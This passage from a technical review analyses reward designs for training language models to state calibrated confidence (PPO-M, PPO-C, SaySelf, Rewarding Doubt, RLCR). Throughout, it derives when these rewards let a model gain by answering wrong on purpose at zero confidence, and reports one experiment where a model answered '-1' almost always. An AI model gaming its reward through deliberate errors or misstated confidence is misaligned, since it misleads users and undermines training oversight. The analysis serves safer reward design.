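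A related bias concerns wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average reward scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with added expressions of certainty and −1.86 for statements with expressions of doubt. Plain statements scored highest, so this looks more like a penalty on doubt than a bonus for certainty. The human preference data in the same study show a bias against expressions of doubt but none in favour of certainty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also cites evidence that people notice fewer factual errors in assertive text.

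### PPO-M: retraining the reward model

PPO-M takes preference pairs and makes four versions of each: the better answer with high and with low confidence, and the worse answer with high and with low. It then fine-tunes an existing reward model R with the loss

L = −[ log σ( R(better, high) − R(better, low) ) + log σ( R(worse, low) − R(worse, high) ) ]

averaged over the data. The first term raises the score of a good answer when it comes with high confidence, and the second raises the score of a poor answer when it comes with low confidence. Both compare an answer with itself, so nothing in the loss asks for a good answer to score above a poor one.

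*One Bias After Another* (2026), a later study of reward models, gives the order in which an unbiased judge should rank answers, from best to worst: correct and direct, correct with doubt, wrong with doubt, wrong and direct. PPO-M's loss covers the first and last comparisons in this order but omits the middle one, between correct and wrong answers given with doubt. It even works against that comparison, because it lowers the score of a good answer with low confidence and raises the score of a poor answer with low confidence. If the poor answer's score rose above the good one's, a model would get a higher reward for a deliberate error stated with low confidence than for a correct answer stated the same way.

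PreApproach, the single reward model that lowered accuracy in the experiments of Tao and colleagues, gave higher rewards to the same two combinations and had the same gap. PPO-M, however, was about as accurate as ordinary PPO. Averaged over the six test sets, Llama 3 8B's accuracy was 54.4% with PPO-M and 54.1% with ordinary PPO, and Mistral 7B's was 55.7% with both (own calculation).

Several differences could explain this. PPO-M starts from a reward model that already ranks answers well, and Leng and colleagues say that their data are not meant for training one from scratch. Where the source datasets gave quality scores, they kept only pairs with a large gap between the two answers. Without this filter, a pair of correct mathematical answers would train the reward model to favour low confidence on the rejected one. The data come from twelve datasets with about 2,500 pairs each, so the fine-tuning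 is short. The confidences also vary within each range, but none fall in the middle of the scale.

Another difference is that only a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence, so most of the training rewarded answers alone. This probably isn't what preserved accuracy, because average accuracy was almost the same, at 54.3% (own calculation), when every single-turn prompt asked for a confidence. The score on a chat-quality benchmark did fall, from 8.05 to 7.74. The reward model's earlier training on quality more likely preserved accuracy, but no experiment tests this by removing that training.

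Leng and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding the ordinary ranking loss, and the reward model then separated better from worse answers about as well as before. But the language model trained with it was much worse calibrated. Its ECE was 0.501 on TruthfulQA and 0.229 on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, compared with 0.399 and 0.121 for PPO-M in the main experiment. They don't explain why calibration got worse, but the result is a reason not to assume that a second term in the loss will leave the first one's effect intact.

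### PPO-C: adjusting the score during training

PPO-C removes the stated confidence from the response before the reward model sees it. The reward model returns a score r̂_i for the answer alone, and the reward is then

r_i = r̂_i + w × (r̂_i − Δ) × (s_i − 0.5)

where s_i is the stated confidence, w = 2 in the main experiments, and Δ is a running average of past scores. After each batch, the average moves a tenth of the way towards the batch mean:

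Δ_new = 0.1 × (batch mean) + 0.9 × Δ_old

Suppose that Δ was 0.9 and the new batch averages 1.9. Then Δ becomes 0.19 + 0.81 = 1. A good answer scores 3 and a poor one −1, so they are equally far from the average. The rewards are as follows (own calculation):

| Answer | Stated confidence | Score alone | Adjustment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 3 | +1.6 | 4.6 |
| Good | 0.1 | 3 | −1.6 | 1.4 |
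| Poor | 0.1 | −1 | +1.6 | 0.6 |
| Poor | 0.9 | −1 | −1.6 | −2.6 |

These four rewards follow the unbiased order exactly, including the middle step that PPO-M leaves out. The choice of w guarantees this. With w = 2 the formula simplifies to

r_i = Δ + 2 × s_i × (r̂_i − Δ)

so the stated confidence acts like the size of a bet on the answer being better than average. A confidence of 1 doubles the distance from the average, 0.5 leaves the score unchanged, and 0 pays exactly the average whatever the answer is worth. A better answer can never lower the reward. If w were above 2, it could: at a confidence near 0, improving the answer would then reduce the total (own derivation). Leng and colleagues tried 0.5, 1 and 2, and so stopped at the largest safe value.

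A deliberate error at confidence 0 earns only the average. This is far better than PreApproach, where it could earn the maximum, but the incentive is still incomplete. When the model's best attempt at a question is likely to score below average, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 0, and at 0 a better answer earns nothing extra.

PPO-C also shares the main weakness of CONQORD's alignment reward. Its reward is linear in the stated confidence, so it favours reports of 0 and 1 over an honest 0.6. The two methods share this weakness because both multiply the difference between the confidence and a reference point by the difference between the quality and another reference point. CONQORD takes both reference points from the current batch, whereas PPO-C uses 0.5 for confidence and the running average for quality. Although PPO-C has one reward model and one formula, its reward is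 the sum of a quality score and a confidence term.

In a test on CommonsenseQA, keeping Δ at its initial value instead of updating it as a running average raised ECE from 0.046 to 0.225 and lowered AUROC from 0.58 to 0.51. A likely reason is that answers improve during training, so nearly all of them end up scoring above a fixed Δ, and the formula then rewards high confidence on nearly everything. A slowly moving average has a milder form of the same problem because it lags behind rising scores.

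### Calibration and chat quality

Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, starting from versions trained to follow instructions but not on preferences. The six test sets cover school mathematics, science, everyday knowledge, counting, professional exams and TruthfulQA. They measured general chat quality on MT-Bench (80 multi-turn questions) and Arena-Hard (500 technical requests). The ECE and accuracy columns are averages over the six sets for answers without prior reasoning (own calculation). The rows marked "PPO, asked" are the control in which the unmodified reward model's input includes the stated confidence.

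| Model | Training | ECE | Accuracy | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.426 | 0.515 | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| | PPO | 0.411 | 0.541 | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| | PPO, asked | 0.459 | 0.538 | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| | PPO-M | 0.375 | 0.544 | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| | PPO-C | 0.334 | 0.536 | 7.87 | 13.7 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.396 | 0.552 | 7.65 | 9.2 |
| | PPO | 0.401 | 0.557 | 7.84 | 10.5 |
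| | PPO, asked | 0.411 | 0.554 | 7.83 | 11.7 |
| | PPO-M | 0.327 | 0.557 | 7.95 | 9.9 |
| | PPO-C | 0.353 | 0.551 | 7.92 | 11.4 |

Both methods lowered ECE without much loss of accuracy or chat quality. With PPO-C on Llama 3 8B, raising w from 0.5 to 2 lowered the ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.443 to 0.349, but chat quality fell slightly, from 8.03 to 7.87 on MT-Bench and from 14.7 to 13.7 on Arena-Hard. Combining PPO-M with PPO-C gave an average ECE of 0.436, worse than with ordinary PPO (own calculation).

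The lower ECE is a smaller improvement than it looks, because PPO-M seems to have lowered the stated confidence of most answers by about one point on the ten-point scale. If Mistral was overconfident throughout, its average confidence (accuracy plus ECE) after PPO-M was between 0.85 and 0.91 on all six test sets, although its accuracy ranged from 10% to 89%. After ordinary PPO, its average confidence was between 0.92 and 1.00 (own calculations). Leng and colleagues observed the same shift for Llama 3 8B on TruthfulQA, where the PPO model favoured a confidence of 10 and the PPO-M model favoured 9.

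This shift brings ECE close to zero where the model happens to be right about 90% of the time. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, Mistral's ECE after PPO-M was 0.011, with an AUROC of 0.51. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where the model got 10% right without reasoning, ECE was still 0.80. Mistral's average AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.52 (own calculation), which contradicts the paper's general claim that PPO-M improves discrimination. Results were better when the model reasoned before answering, with Mistral's AUROC on GSM8K rising from 0.52 to 0.60.

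PPO-M's loss worked better as an addition to DPO. The combined method, CDPO, keeps DPO's preference term and adds the two confidence comparisons. For Mistral 7B, it cut average ECE from 0.395 to 0.264 and raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.61 (own calculations), with slightly higher chat scores. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached an ECE of 0.325, so about half the drop came from the additional training data.

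### When the judge is wrong

PPO-C rewards stated confidence that matches the reward model's score, whether or not the answer is correct. If the poor answer in the worked example had been wrong but fluent enough to score 3, it would have received a reward of 4.6 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.4 at 0.1. Training would then teach the model to state high confidence in wrong answers that sound persuasive. CONQORD has the same limitation, and so does PPO-M, because it relies on preference labels to decide which answer counts as better.

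A response's wording can still express doubt after the confidence number is removed. *One Bias After Another* found that every reward model it tested scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer contained doubt, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Under PPO-C, a correct but hedged answer could therefore score below average, and the formula would then reward the model for stating low confidence in it. The study's correction reduced the bias in all the models tested, but *BiasReducer* (2026) still lists confidence and hedging among the biases reward models need to overcome.

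Even an unbiased preference score isn't the probability that an answer is correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) applied the sigmoid function σ to the scores of a strong reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, and treated the results as probabilities of being correct. The average was 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct.

### A calibrated judge in place of an answer key

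Agnihotri and Kapoor's alternative is a judge whose output is calibrated. Their judge has about 26 billion parameters, and its makers added a trained output layer to an open language model for it. It receives a problem and a response, answers the question of whether the final answer is correct, and gives a probability without writing any text. Agnihotri and Kapoor ask the question with the two options in both orders and average the results, because judges tend to favour an option for its position. They then correct the probability p with a two-parameter formula known as Platt scaling:

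r = σ( a × log( p / (1 − p) ) + b )

They fitted a = 1.036 and b = −0.556 on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept both fixed during training. The correction changes 0.9 to 0.85 and 0.5 to 0.36 (own calculation). The corrected value, r, is the reward. The judge is never given the known solution.

To test it, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on mathematics problems that do have an answer key, and withheld the key from every run but one. After 100 steps, accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH500 was:

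| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random 0 or 1 | 72.8% |
| Same underlying model, ordinary token probabilities | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge matched the answer key, and the random reward rules out training alone as the cause of the gain. It is less clear that better calibration mattered. The judge in the third row received the same Platt correction but had nearly twice the ECE on the answers produced in training (0.141 against 0.074), yet the 1.3-point gap between the two judges' results is within the noise.

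One reason to expect a small difference is that GRPO compares answers to the same question, so adding 0.1 to the judge's score for all eight answers leaves their advantages unchanged. The same error would affect a confidence reward. Suppose the reward is −(q − r)², where q is the model's stated confidence and r is the judge's probability. The best q would be the average r over answers that the model can't tell apart. If the judge is calibrated, this average equals the true frequency of success, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. If the judge's probabilities are 0.1 too high, the model learns to be overconfident by 0.1 (own derivation). Agnihotri and Kapoor did not test this, since they trained only answers, not stated confidence.

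Their results also show where such a reward would go wrong. On 1,758 problems that the small model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. Training on these problems with the judge's scores reached 74.1% on MATH500, against 75.3% with the answer key, a difference within the noise. The judge's scores included partial credit for sound early steps. On programming tasks, before correction, only 74% of the answers the judge rated above 0.9 were right. Fitting the correction on 100 labelled programming answers reduced ECE from 0.142 to 0.090, so the judge needs some known answers from each new field to stay reliable.

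These results come from one training run per reward, on one small model and only in mathematics. The judge is more than ten times the size of the model being trained, and Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge.

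## Rewarding confidence alone: SaySelf and Rewarding Doubt

When an answer key exists, training doesn't need a learned judge, and a proper scoring rule can score the stated confidence against whether the answer was correct. *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the Brier score, and *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score. *Rewarding Doubt* was also published at the machine learning conference ICLR with the authors in a different order (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026).

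Damani and colleagues object that both methods "optimize solely for calibration" and that a model could exploit this by deliberately answering wrongly with a confidence of 0. The objection is correct for the scoring rules taken alone, but whether it applies to the two methods depends on which tokens the reward trains.

### What a calibration score pays for

For an answer with probability p of being right and an honest confidence, the Brier reward (the score with its sign flipped) is −p(1 − p) on average, and the logarithmic reward is

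p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

A deliberate error at confidence 0 earns 0 under both rules, and no response can earn more than that (own calculations):

| Response | Expected Brier reward | Expected logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best attempt, 95% likely to be right | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| Best attempt, 70% likely to be right | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| Best attempt, 50% likely to be right | −0.25 | −0.69 |
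| Best attempt, 30% likely to be right | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| Deliberate error at confidence 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows for 70% and 30% are identical. On a true-or-false question, a model that thinks "true" is 70% likely would earn as much by answering "false" with a confidence of 0.3 as by answering "true" with a confidence of 0.7. If the grader counts "I don't know" as wrong, giving that reply with a confidence of 0 earns the maximum reward. A user might welcome the reply on a question the model cannot answer, but it earns the same reward on a question the model usually gets right.

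Training moves in small steps, so the effect of a slight change in accuracy also matters. For an honest model, the expected Brier reward changes with p at the rate 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when it is below (own derivation). The reward therefore pushes accuracy towards 100% on a question the model gets right 80% of the time, and towards 0% on one it gets right 30% of the time. Average accuracy might barely change while the model gets worse at hard questions.

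Most models, however, are overconfident at the start of training, which protects the accuracy of their answers for a while. At a fixed stated confidence q, a right answer earns 2q − 1 more than a wrong one under the Brier score. If a model states 0.9 for every answer, the difference is 0.8, so the score works much like a correctness reward. Wrong answers earn more than right ones only once the model has learned to state confidence below 0.5 on hard questions (own derivation). A short training run may end before that happens.

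Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call the exploit "confidence reward hacking". To rule it out, they require an honest model's expected reward to rise with its probability p of being right. The Brier and logarithmic scores fail this condition on their own, because their expected rewards fall as p rises from 0 to 0.5. Tan and colleagues point out that Damani and colleagues gave no concrete evidence of such hacking on practical datasets. From their own experiments on HotpotQA and mathematics problems, they report that selective hacking can arise under rewards that fail the condition and that rewards that meet it resist hacking.

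### SaySelf: a Brier reward for the whole response

SaySelf trains a model to write a reasoning chain with an answer, a short explanation of its uncertainty, and a confidence from 1 to 10. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on examples from 90,000 HotpotQA questions. Xu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question from Mistral 7B and grouped similar ones. They kept a correct response as the example and set its confidence according to its group's share of the 100 responses, so a correct response from a group of 34 got a confidence of 3. GPT-4 compared the groups and wrote the explanation.

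They dropped every question that had no correct response, so all the example answers are right, including those with low confidence. After this stage, the model tended to state similar confidences for everything, too low on right answers and too high on wrong ones. The second stage is meant to correct this with PPO and the reward, which they print as

R = 1 − 2 × ( I(response) − confidence level )²

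where I(response) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the confidence level runs from 0 to 1.

This reward has no term that depends on correctness alone, although Xu and colleagues say it takes both accuracy and confidence into account. The constant 1 is the same for every response and the factor of 2 only changes the scale, so the formula is a Brier score rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A right answer with a confidence of 1 gets a reward of 1, and so does a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. An answer that is 70% likely to be right, given with a confidence of 0.7, gets 0.58 on average. If the lowest confidence on the ten-point scale counts as 0.1 instead of 0, a deliberately wrong answer with that confidence still gets 0.98 (own calculations).

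PPO applies this reward to the whole response, including the answer, so in principle the objection from Damani and colleagues applies fully to SaySelf. They also say that both earlier methods covered only non-reasoning tasks. This is less fair to SaySelf, whose model, like theirs, writes reasoning chains and trains on HotpotQA.

Xu and colleagues reported accuracy with and without the reinforcement learning stage, though they didn't test for deliberate errors. They also tried a simpler reward, which adds the stated confidence when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent for Mistral 7B. HotpotQA is the only dataset the model trained on.

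| Test set | No reinforcement learning | SaySelf's reward | Simpler reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.1 | 35.9 | 37.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.7 | 53.5 | 57.2 |
| StrategyQA (true-or-false questions) | 53.4 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 55.2 | 53.9 | 54.4 |
| HaluEval (hallucination) | 85.3 | 84.3 | 84.5 |
| ParaRel (paraphrased facts) | 62.0 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| Average (own calculation) | 56.6 | 58.4 | 59.5 |

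SaySelf's reward raised average accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered accuracy by about a point on three datasets. One of these was HotpotQA, where any exploit learned in training should show most clearly. Drops this small could easily be due to chance, and no other result in the paper suggests that the model learned to make errors deliberately.

The simpler reward did better on five of the six sets. Some algebra suggests why. With a for the outcome and q for the confidence, it equals

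a − |a − q|

which is a correctness reward minus the plain distance between confidence and outcome (own derivation). So the simpler reward contains the correctness term that SaySelf's lacks, and at any given stated confidence a wrong answer never earns more than a right one. The gap in accuracy is only 1.1 points on average, though, so it is weak evidence that the missing term mattered.

But the simpler reward made the model's stated confidence useless, because plain distance isn't a proper scoring rule. Average AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.60 before reinforcement learning and 0.67 with SaySelf's reward (own calculations). On five of the six datasets, the reported calibration error was within 0.04 of what a model would get by claiming certainty every time. On HotpotQA, where the model was right 37% of the time, it would have earned more reward by stating a confidence of 0 every time. So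 unless the training questions were much easier, training stopped well short of the behaviour this reward favours. Xu and colleagues report that training took about an hour. Training with SaySelf's own reward may also have stopped short, in which case its steady accuracy is weak evidence of what longer training would do.

AUROC is a better measure of SaySelf's gains than ECE, because the formula the paper prints for ECE is not the usual one. It averages |a − q| over single answers without sorting them into bins, so, as with the simpler reward, claiming certainty can score better than an honest report. SaySelf's reward lowered this ECE on HotpotQA from 0.370 to 0.356, but neither figure can be compared with ECE in other papers. In a separate test on a reading-comprehension set in which some questions have no answer, the trained model stated an average confidence of 0.74 on answerable questions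 and 0.50 on unanswerable ones, the widest gap of the seven methods compared.

### Rewarding Doubt: a logarithmic reward for a fixed answer

Stangel and colleagues describe their reward as a bet, in which high confidence wins more if the answer is right and loses more if it is wrong. With q for the stated confidence, the reward is

R = log( max(q, ε) ) for a right answer

R = log( min(1 − q, 1 − ε) ) for a wrong answer

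with ε = 0.001. The clipping is there because log 0 is undefined, but the second line as printed still gives log 0 for a wrong answer with a confidence of 1. Elsewhere in the paper, Stangel and colleagues say that they keep confidence between 0.001 and 0.999, which solves the problem and is probably what the code does. The worst possible reward is then −6.9.

The model writes its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Because the reward is logarithmic, raising the stated confidence from 9 to 10 lowers the reward for a wrong answer from −2.3 to −6.9 but increases the reward for a right answer by only 0.1. Writing 10 therefore gives a higher expected reward than writing 9 only when the answer is at least 97.8% likely to be right (own calculation).

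Rewarding Doubt differs from SaySelf mainly in what the reward trains. The model first writes its answer and stops before the confidence. In a second step, it receives the question and the finished answer as input and writes only the confidence. Reinforcement learning trains only this second step. A deliberately wrong answer may score well, but training never makes the tokens of that answer more probable. The objection from Damani and colleagues therefore applies to the scoring rule but not to Rewarding Doubt as a training procedure.

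Stangel and colleagues note that a model could collect the maximum reward by always answering wrongly with a confidence of 0, and they add 0.25 to the reward for every right answer to discourage this exploit. The bonus has no effect, however, because the answer is already fixed when the model writes its confidence, and the bonus is the same whatever that confidence is.

Even if the reward did reach the answer, the 0.25 bonus for correct answers would be too small to discourage deliberate errors on every question. Stangel and colleagues rescale the logarithmic reward to run from −1 to 1. With the bonus, an honest answer that is 70% likely to be right then earns 0.998 on average, while a deliberate error earns 1. The bonus would make an honest attempt the better choice only above about 70%, and it would have to be 2 to do so for every question (own calculations). Anyone who used this reward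 but trained the whole response, as SaySelf does, would bring back the incentive for deliberate errors.

### Calibration and accuracy after training

For the main experiments, Stangel and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for two passes through TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They used PPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, here 42 million next to 8 billion. An answer counted as right if its word overlap with a reference answer exceeded a threshold. They trained another version on QAMPARI, where each question has several right answers and the model states a confidence for each. To check that the method works on other models, they repeated the TriviaQA training on four of them:

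| Model | Rewarding Doubt | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 0.277 | 0.68 | 66.6% |
| | After | 0.026 | 0.88 | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Before | 0.533 | 0.60 | 41.9% |
| | After | 0.148 | 0.91 | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Before | 0.362 | 0.58 | 52.4% |
| | After | 0.130 | 0.89 | 52.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Before | 0.321 | 0.56 | 66.9% |
| | After | 0.092 | 0.86 | 68.3% |

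Rewarding Doubt greatly improved discrimination as well as calibration, whereas the gains from CONQORD and PPO-M came mostly from lowering confidence overall. Before training, Llama 3 8B mostly stated a confidence of 8 or above, and afterwards it used a wider range of numbers. Rewarding Doubt has the advantage of training on questions with known answers, while CONQORD and PPO-M had only a preference model's scores or labels to learn from.

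Accuracy changed by no more than two points for any of the four models. Stangel and colleagues describe it as stable, but the 1.6-point fall for Llama 3.1 8B is probably real, since the two 95% confidence intervals barely overlap. Gemma gained 1.4 points. The reward cannot have caused either change directly, but the same network produces the answer and the confidence, so training one can shift the other. Because accuracy moved in both directions, the changes look more like such side effects than like a model learning to answer incorrectly.

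On QAMPARI, ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082 and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.69, while accuracy fell from 25.5% to 24.8%. A second table in the paper gives an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.73 for what appears to be the same test, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

### The case for having the model write its own confidence

Other methods estimate confidence from outside the text. A probe is a small network that reads the language model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is right. Self-consistency samples many answers and measures how far they agree. Rewarding Doubt argues for training the model to express confidence itself, on the grounds that methods that estimate confidence without training the model calibrate poorly and give it no awareness of its own uncertainty. If a model learns to repeat a probe's estimate, its calibration can't be better than the probe's.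 Self-consistency is also slow, since the paper's version samples ten chains of reasoning per question. A written confidence takes only a few extra tokens and no second model.

The results on TriviaQA only partly support this case. A trained probe had a lower ECE than Rewarding Doubt on all four models in the table, with the widest gap on Qwen2.5 3B (0.019 against 0.148). Rewarding Doubt had the higher AUROC on three of the four. However, the two methods were tested on different answers, because the probe's prompt did not ask the model to state its confidence. Qwen2.5 3B got 25% of the questions right with that prompt and 42% with the Rewarding Doubt prompt.

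The evidence is better on new tasks. Stangel and colleagues tested the model trained on TriviaQA, without further training, on two multiple-choice datasets, CommonsenseQA and MedQA (medical exam questions).

| Test set | Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Untrained model, stated confidence | 0.282 | 0.54 | 68.6% |
| | Trained probe | 0.482 | 0.54 | 71.1% |
| | Rewarding Doubt | 0.293 | 0.64 | 71.6% |
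| MedQA | Untrained model, stated confidence | 0.448 | 0.51 | 50.7% |
| | Trained probe | 0.210 | 0.55 | 50.5% |
| | Rewarding Doubt | 0.115 | 0.66 | 51.6% |

Rewarding Doubt did better than the probe on both sets, so the model seems to have learned something about its own uncertainty that isn't specific to trivia. Its AUROC was still far below the 0.86 that the same model reached on TriviaQA. On CommonsenseQA, ECE didn't improve, and it was too high to come from overconfidence alone. A model that claimed certainty on every answer and was right 71.6% of the time would have an ECE of only 0.284, so the trained model must have been too doubtful about some of its answers (own calculation).

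The skill also transferred from single answers to lists of answers. On QAMPARI, a model trained only on single answers had an ECE of 0.178, compared with 0.532 for the untrained model and 0.106 for one trained on lists. Stangel and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Damani and colleagues expect deliberate errors particularly in larger models, so it remains unknown whether such models would make them under a method that, like SaySelf, also trains the answer.

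Stangel and colleagues want confidence to be part of what the model writes, but Rewarding Doubt trains that confidence separately from the answer, so its reward can't improve the answers. RLCR trains both at once by adding a correctness reward to the Brier score, and DCPO does so by giving answer and confidence tokens different advantages. With Rewarding Doubt, a developer who also wants better answers has to train the model to answer better first, because any later gain in accuracy would leave the learned confidence out of date.

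## A correctness reward plus a Brier score: RLCR

In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), Damani and colleagues add a Brier term for stated confidence to the usual correctness reward for reasoning models, so a single training run improves both the answer and the confidence. The main theoretical question is whether the one point for a correct answer is enough to prevent the deliberate errors that the Brier term alone would reward.

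### The output and the reward

The model writes its response in four marked parts: its reasoning, the final answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. For training on HotpotQA, the prompt includes instructions to name specific uncertainties and not to suggest corrections. The model receives a separate format reward for writing all four parts in the right order.

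In one example, the question is the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the paragraphs that give the answer have been removed. The RLCR model writes that he appeared in French and Italian films and answers "French". It adds that the text never states his nationality and gives a confidence of 0.4. A model trained only on correctness answers "American".

With a = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence, the reward is

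R = a − (q − a)²

It takes these values (own calculation):

| Answer | Confidence 1 | Confidence 0.5 | Confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |

At any given confidence q, the reward for a right answer is 2q higher than for a wrong one. Since q is never negative, a wrong answer can't get a higher reward than a right one with the same confidence, even early in training when the confidence is poorly calibrated. At a confidence of 0 the difference disappears, as it does in PPO-C.

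### Why the likeliest answer earns the most

If the answer has probability p of being right, the correctness reward is p on average and the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The expected total is therefore

E[R] = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, stating confidence q = p maximizes the expected reward. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results in one theorem. If a model considers one answer 60% likely to be right and another 30% likely, and states those confidences, its expected reward is 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0.

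The probability here is the one the model could estimate from the information available to it. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an answer, once written, is either right or wrong. The theorem also describes the best possible behaviour, which training may not reach.

RLCR can also be understood through the exams that Kalai and colleagues propose, which have a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Suppose a model takes one exam for every threshold t between 0 and 1, and answers only when its stated confidence exceeds t. If each exam has weight 2(1 − t), the model's average score equals the RLCR reward (own calculation). For example, a right answer with a stated confidence of 0.5 earns points on every exam with a threshold below 0.5, and the weighted points add up to 0.75. Misstating confidence lowers the expected score because the model either answers when the likely penalty outweighs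 the likely gain or abstains when answering would help. Tan and colleagues prove that an average of such exams never rewards deliberate errors, for any non-negative weights that keep the average finite.

The squared form weakens the incentive to improve on questions the model nearly always gets wrong, although any improvement still increases an honest model's expected reward. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to that reward, while raising it from 85% to 90% adds 0.0875. Under correctness-only training, either improvement would add 0.05 (own calculations).

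### How the weight changes the result

The theorem holds for equal weights on the two terms. If the Brier term has weight w, an honest answer earns on average

p − w × p(1 − p)

A deliberate error still earns 0, so the honest answer earns more only if p is above 1 − 1/w. When w is at most 1, this is true of every answer with any chance of being right. The threshold is 0.5 for w = 2 and 0.75 for w = 4. The table gives the expected reward of an honest answer for three weights, and for a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score (own calculations).

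| Chance of being right | Brier, w = 0.5 | Brier, w = 1 | Brier, w = 2 | Logarithmic, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |

At w = 2, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns less than one with a 10% chance, and both earn less than a deliberate error. The expected reward falls as p, the chance of being right, rises from 0 to 0.25, and increases after that. A model that is right 40% of the time would therefore gain from a small improvement, but would gain more by answering wrong on purpose (own derivation). Training that moves in small steps might never find the larger gain.

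Tan and colleagues observed deliberate errors on some questions under rewards that leave this incentive in place. By the formula for w = 2, these errors should be most common on hard questions, because the chance of a correct answer is more often below the threshold of 0.5.

RLCR's weight of 1 is the largest safe value. A designer who wants a margin against deliberate errors can choose a smaller weight, since q = p remains the best report at any positive weight. However, a smaller weight weakens the incentive to state confidence accurately. At weight 0.5, being off by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.02, compared with 0.04 at weight 1 (own calculation).

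### Which scoring rules are safe

The same reasoning applies to other proper scoring rules. Write S(q, 1) for the loss at confidence q when the answer is right, S(q, 0) for the loss when it is wrong, and λ for the correctness reward. An honest model's expected reward is

W(p) = λp − p × S(p, 1) − (1 − p) × S(p, 0)

When p rises slightly, the honest confidence rises with it. That change in confidence has no first-order effect on the reward, because an honest report is already the best one. What remains is the slope

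W′(p) = λ − [ S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ]

The expected reward never falls as p rises if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p. Damani and colleagues give this condition, and their printed proof has some sign errors that don't affect the result.

The difference in brackets is how much greater the confidence loss is when the answer is right than when it is wrong. It is larger when the model states a lower confidence. For the Brier score it equals 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is always enough to offset it. For the logarithmic score it equals log((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit. At a confidence of 0.01, the loss is 4.6 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, far more than a correctness reward of 1 can offset (own calculation).

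With a logarithmic score at weight 1, a deliberate error therefore earns more reward than an honest attempt whenever p is below about 0.65. A larger correctness reward shrinks this range but can't eliminate it. At λ = 5, a deliberate error still earns more reward when p is below about 0.018 (own calculations).

Damani and colleagues summarise the condition as requiring a bounded scoring rule. A bounded rule guarantees only that some correctness reward is large enough. A reward of 1 can still be too small, as it is with the Brier score at weight 2. Clipping confidence, as in Rewarding Doubt, bounds the logarithmic score, but with confidence limited to between 0.001 and 0.999, the correctness reward would have to be about 6.9 (own calculation).

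A reward can also be safe without being bounded. Tan and colleagues show that a proper reward that rises with confidence on right answers and falls with it on wrong ones never favours deliberate errors if, near a confidence of 0, a right answer receives at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR just meets this condition, since both receive 0. So does a reward of q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one, even though its penalty for confident errors is unlimited. The ordinary logarithmic score fails the condition because its penalty for unconfident right answers is unlimited.

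Damani and colleagues tried the logarithmic score on an artificial task in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. If it was unsure, it could answer −1 with a confidence of 0. With the Brier score, the model predicted correctly 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic score, it answered −1 almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and an accuracy of 0.

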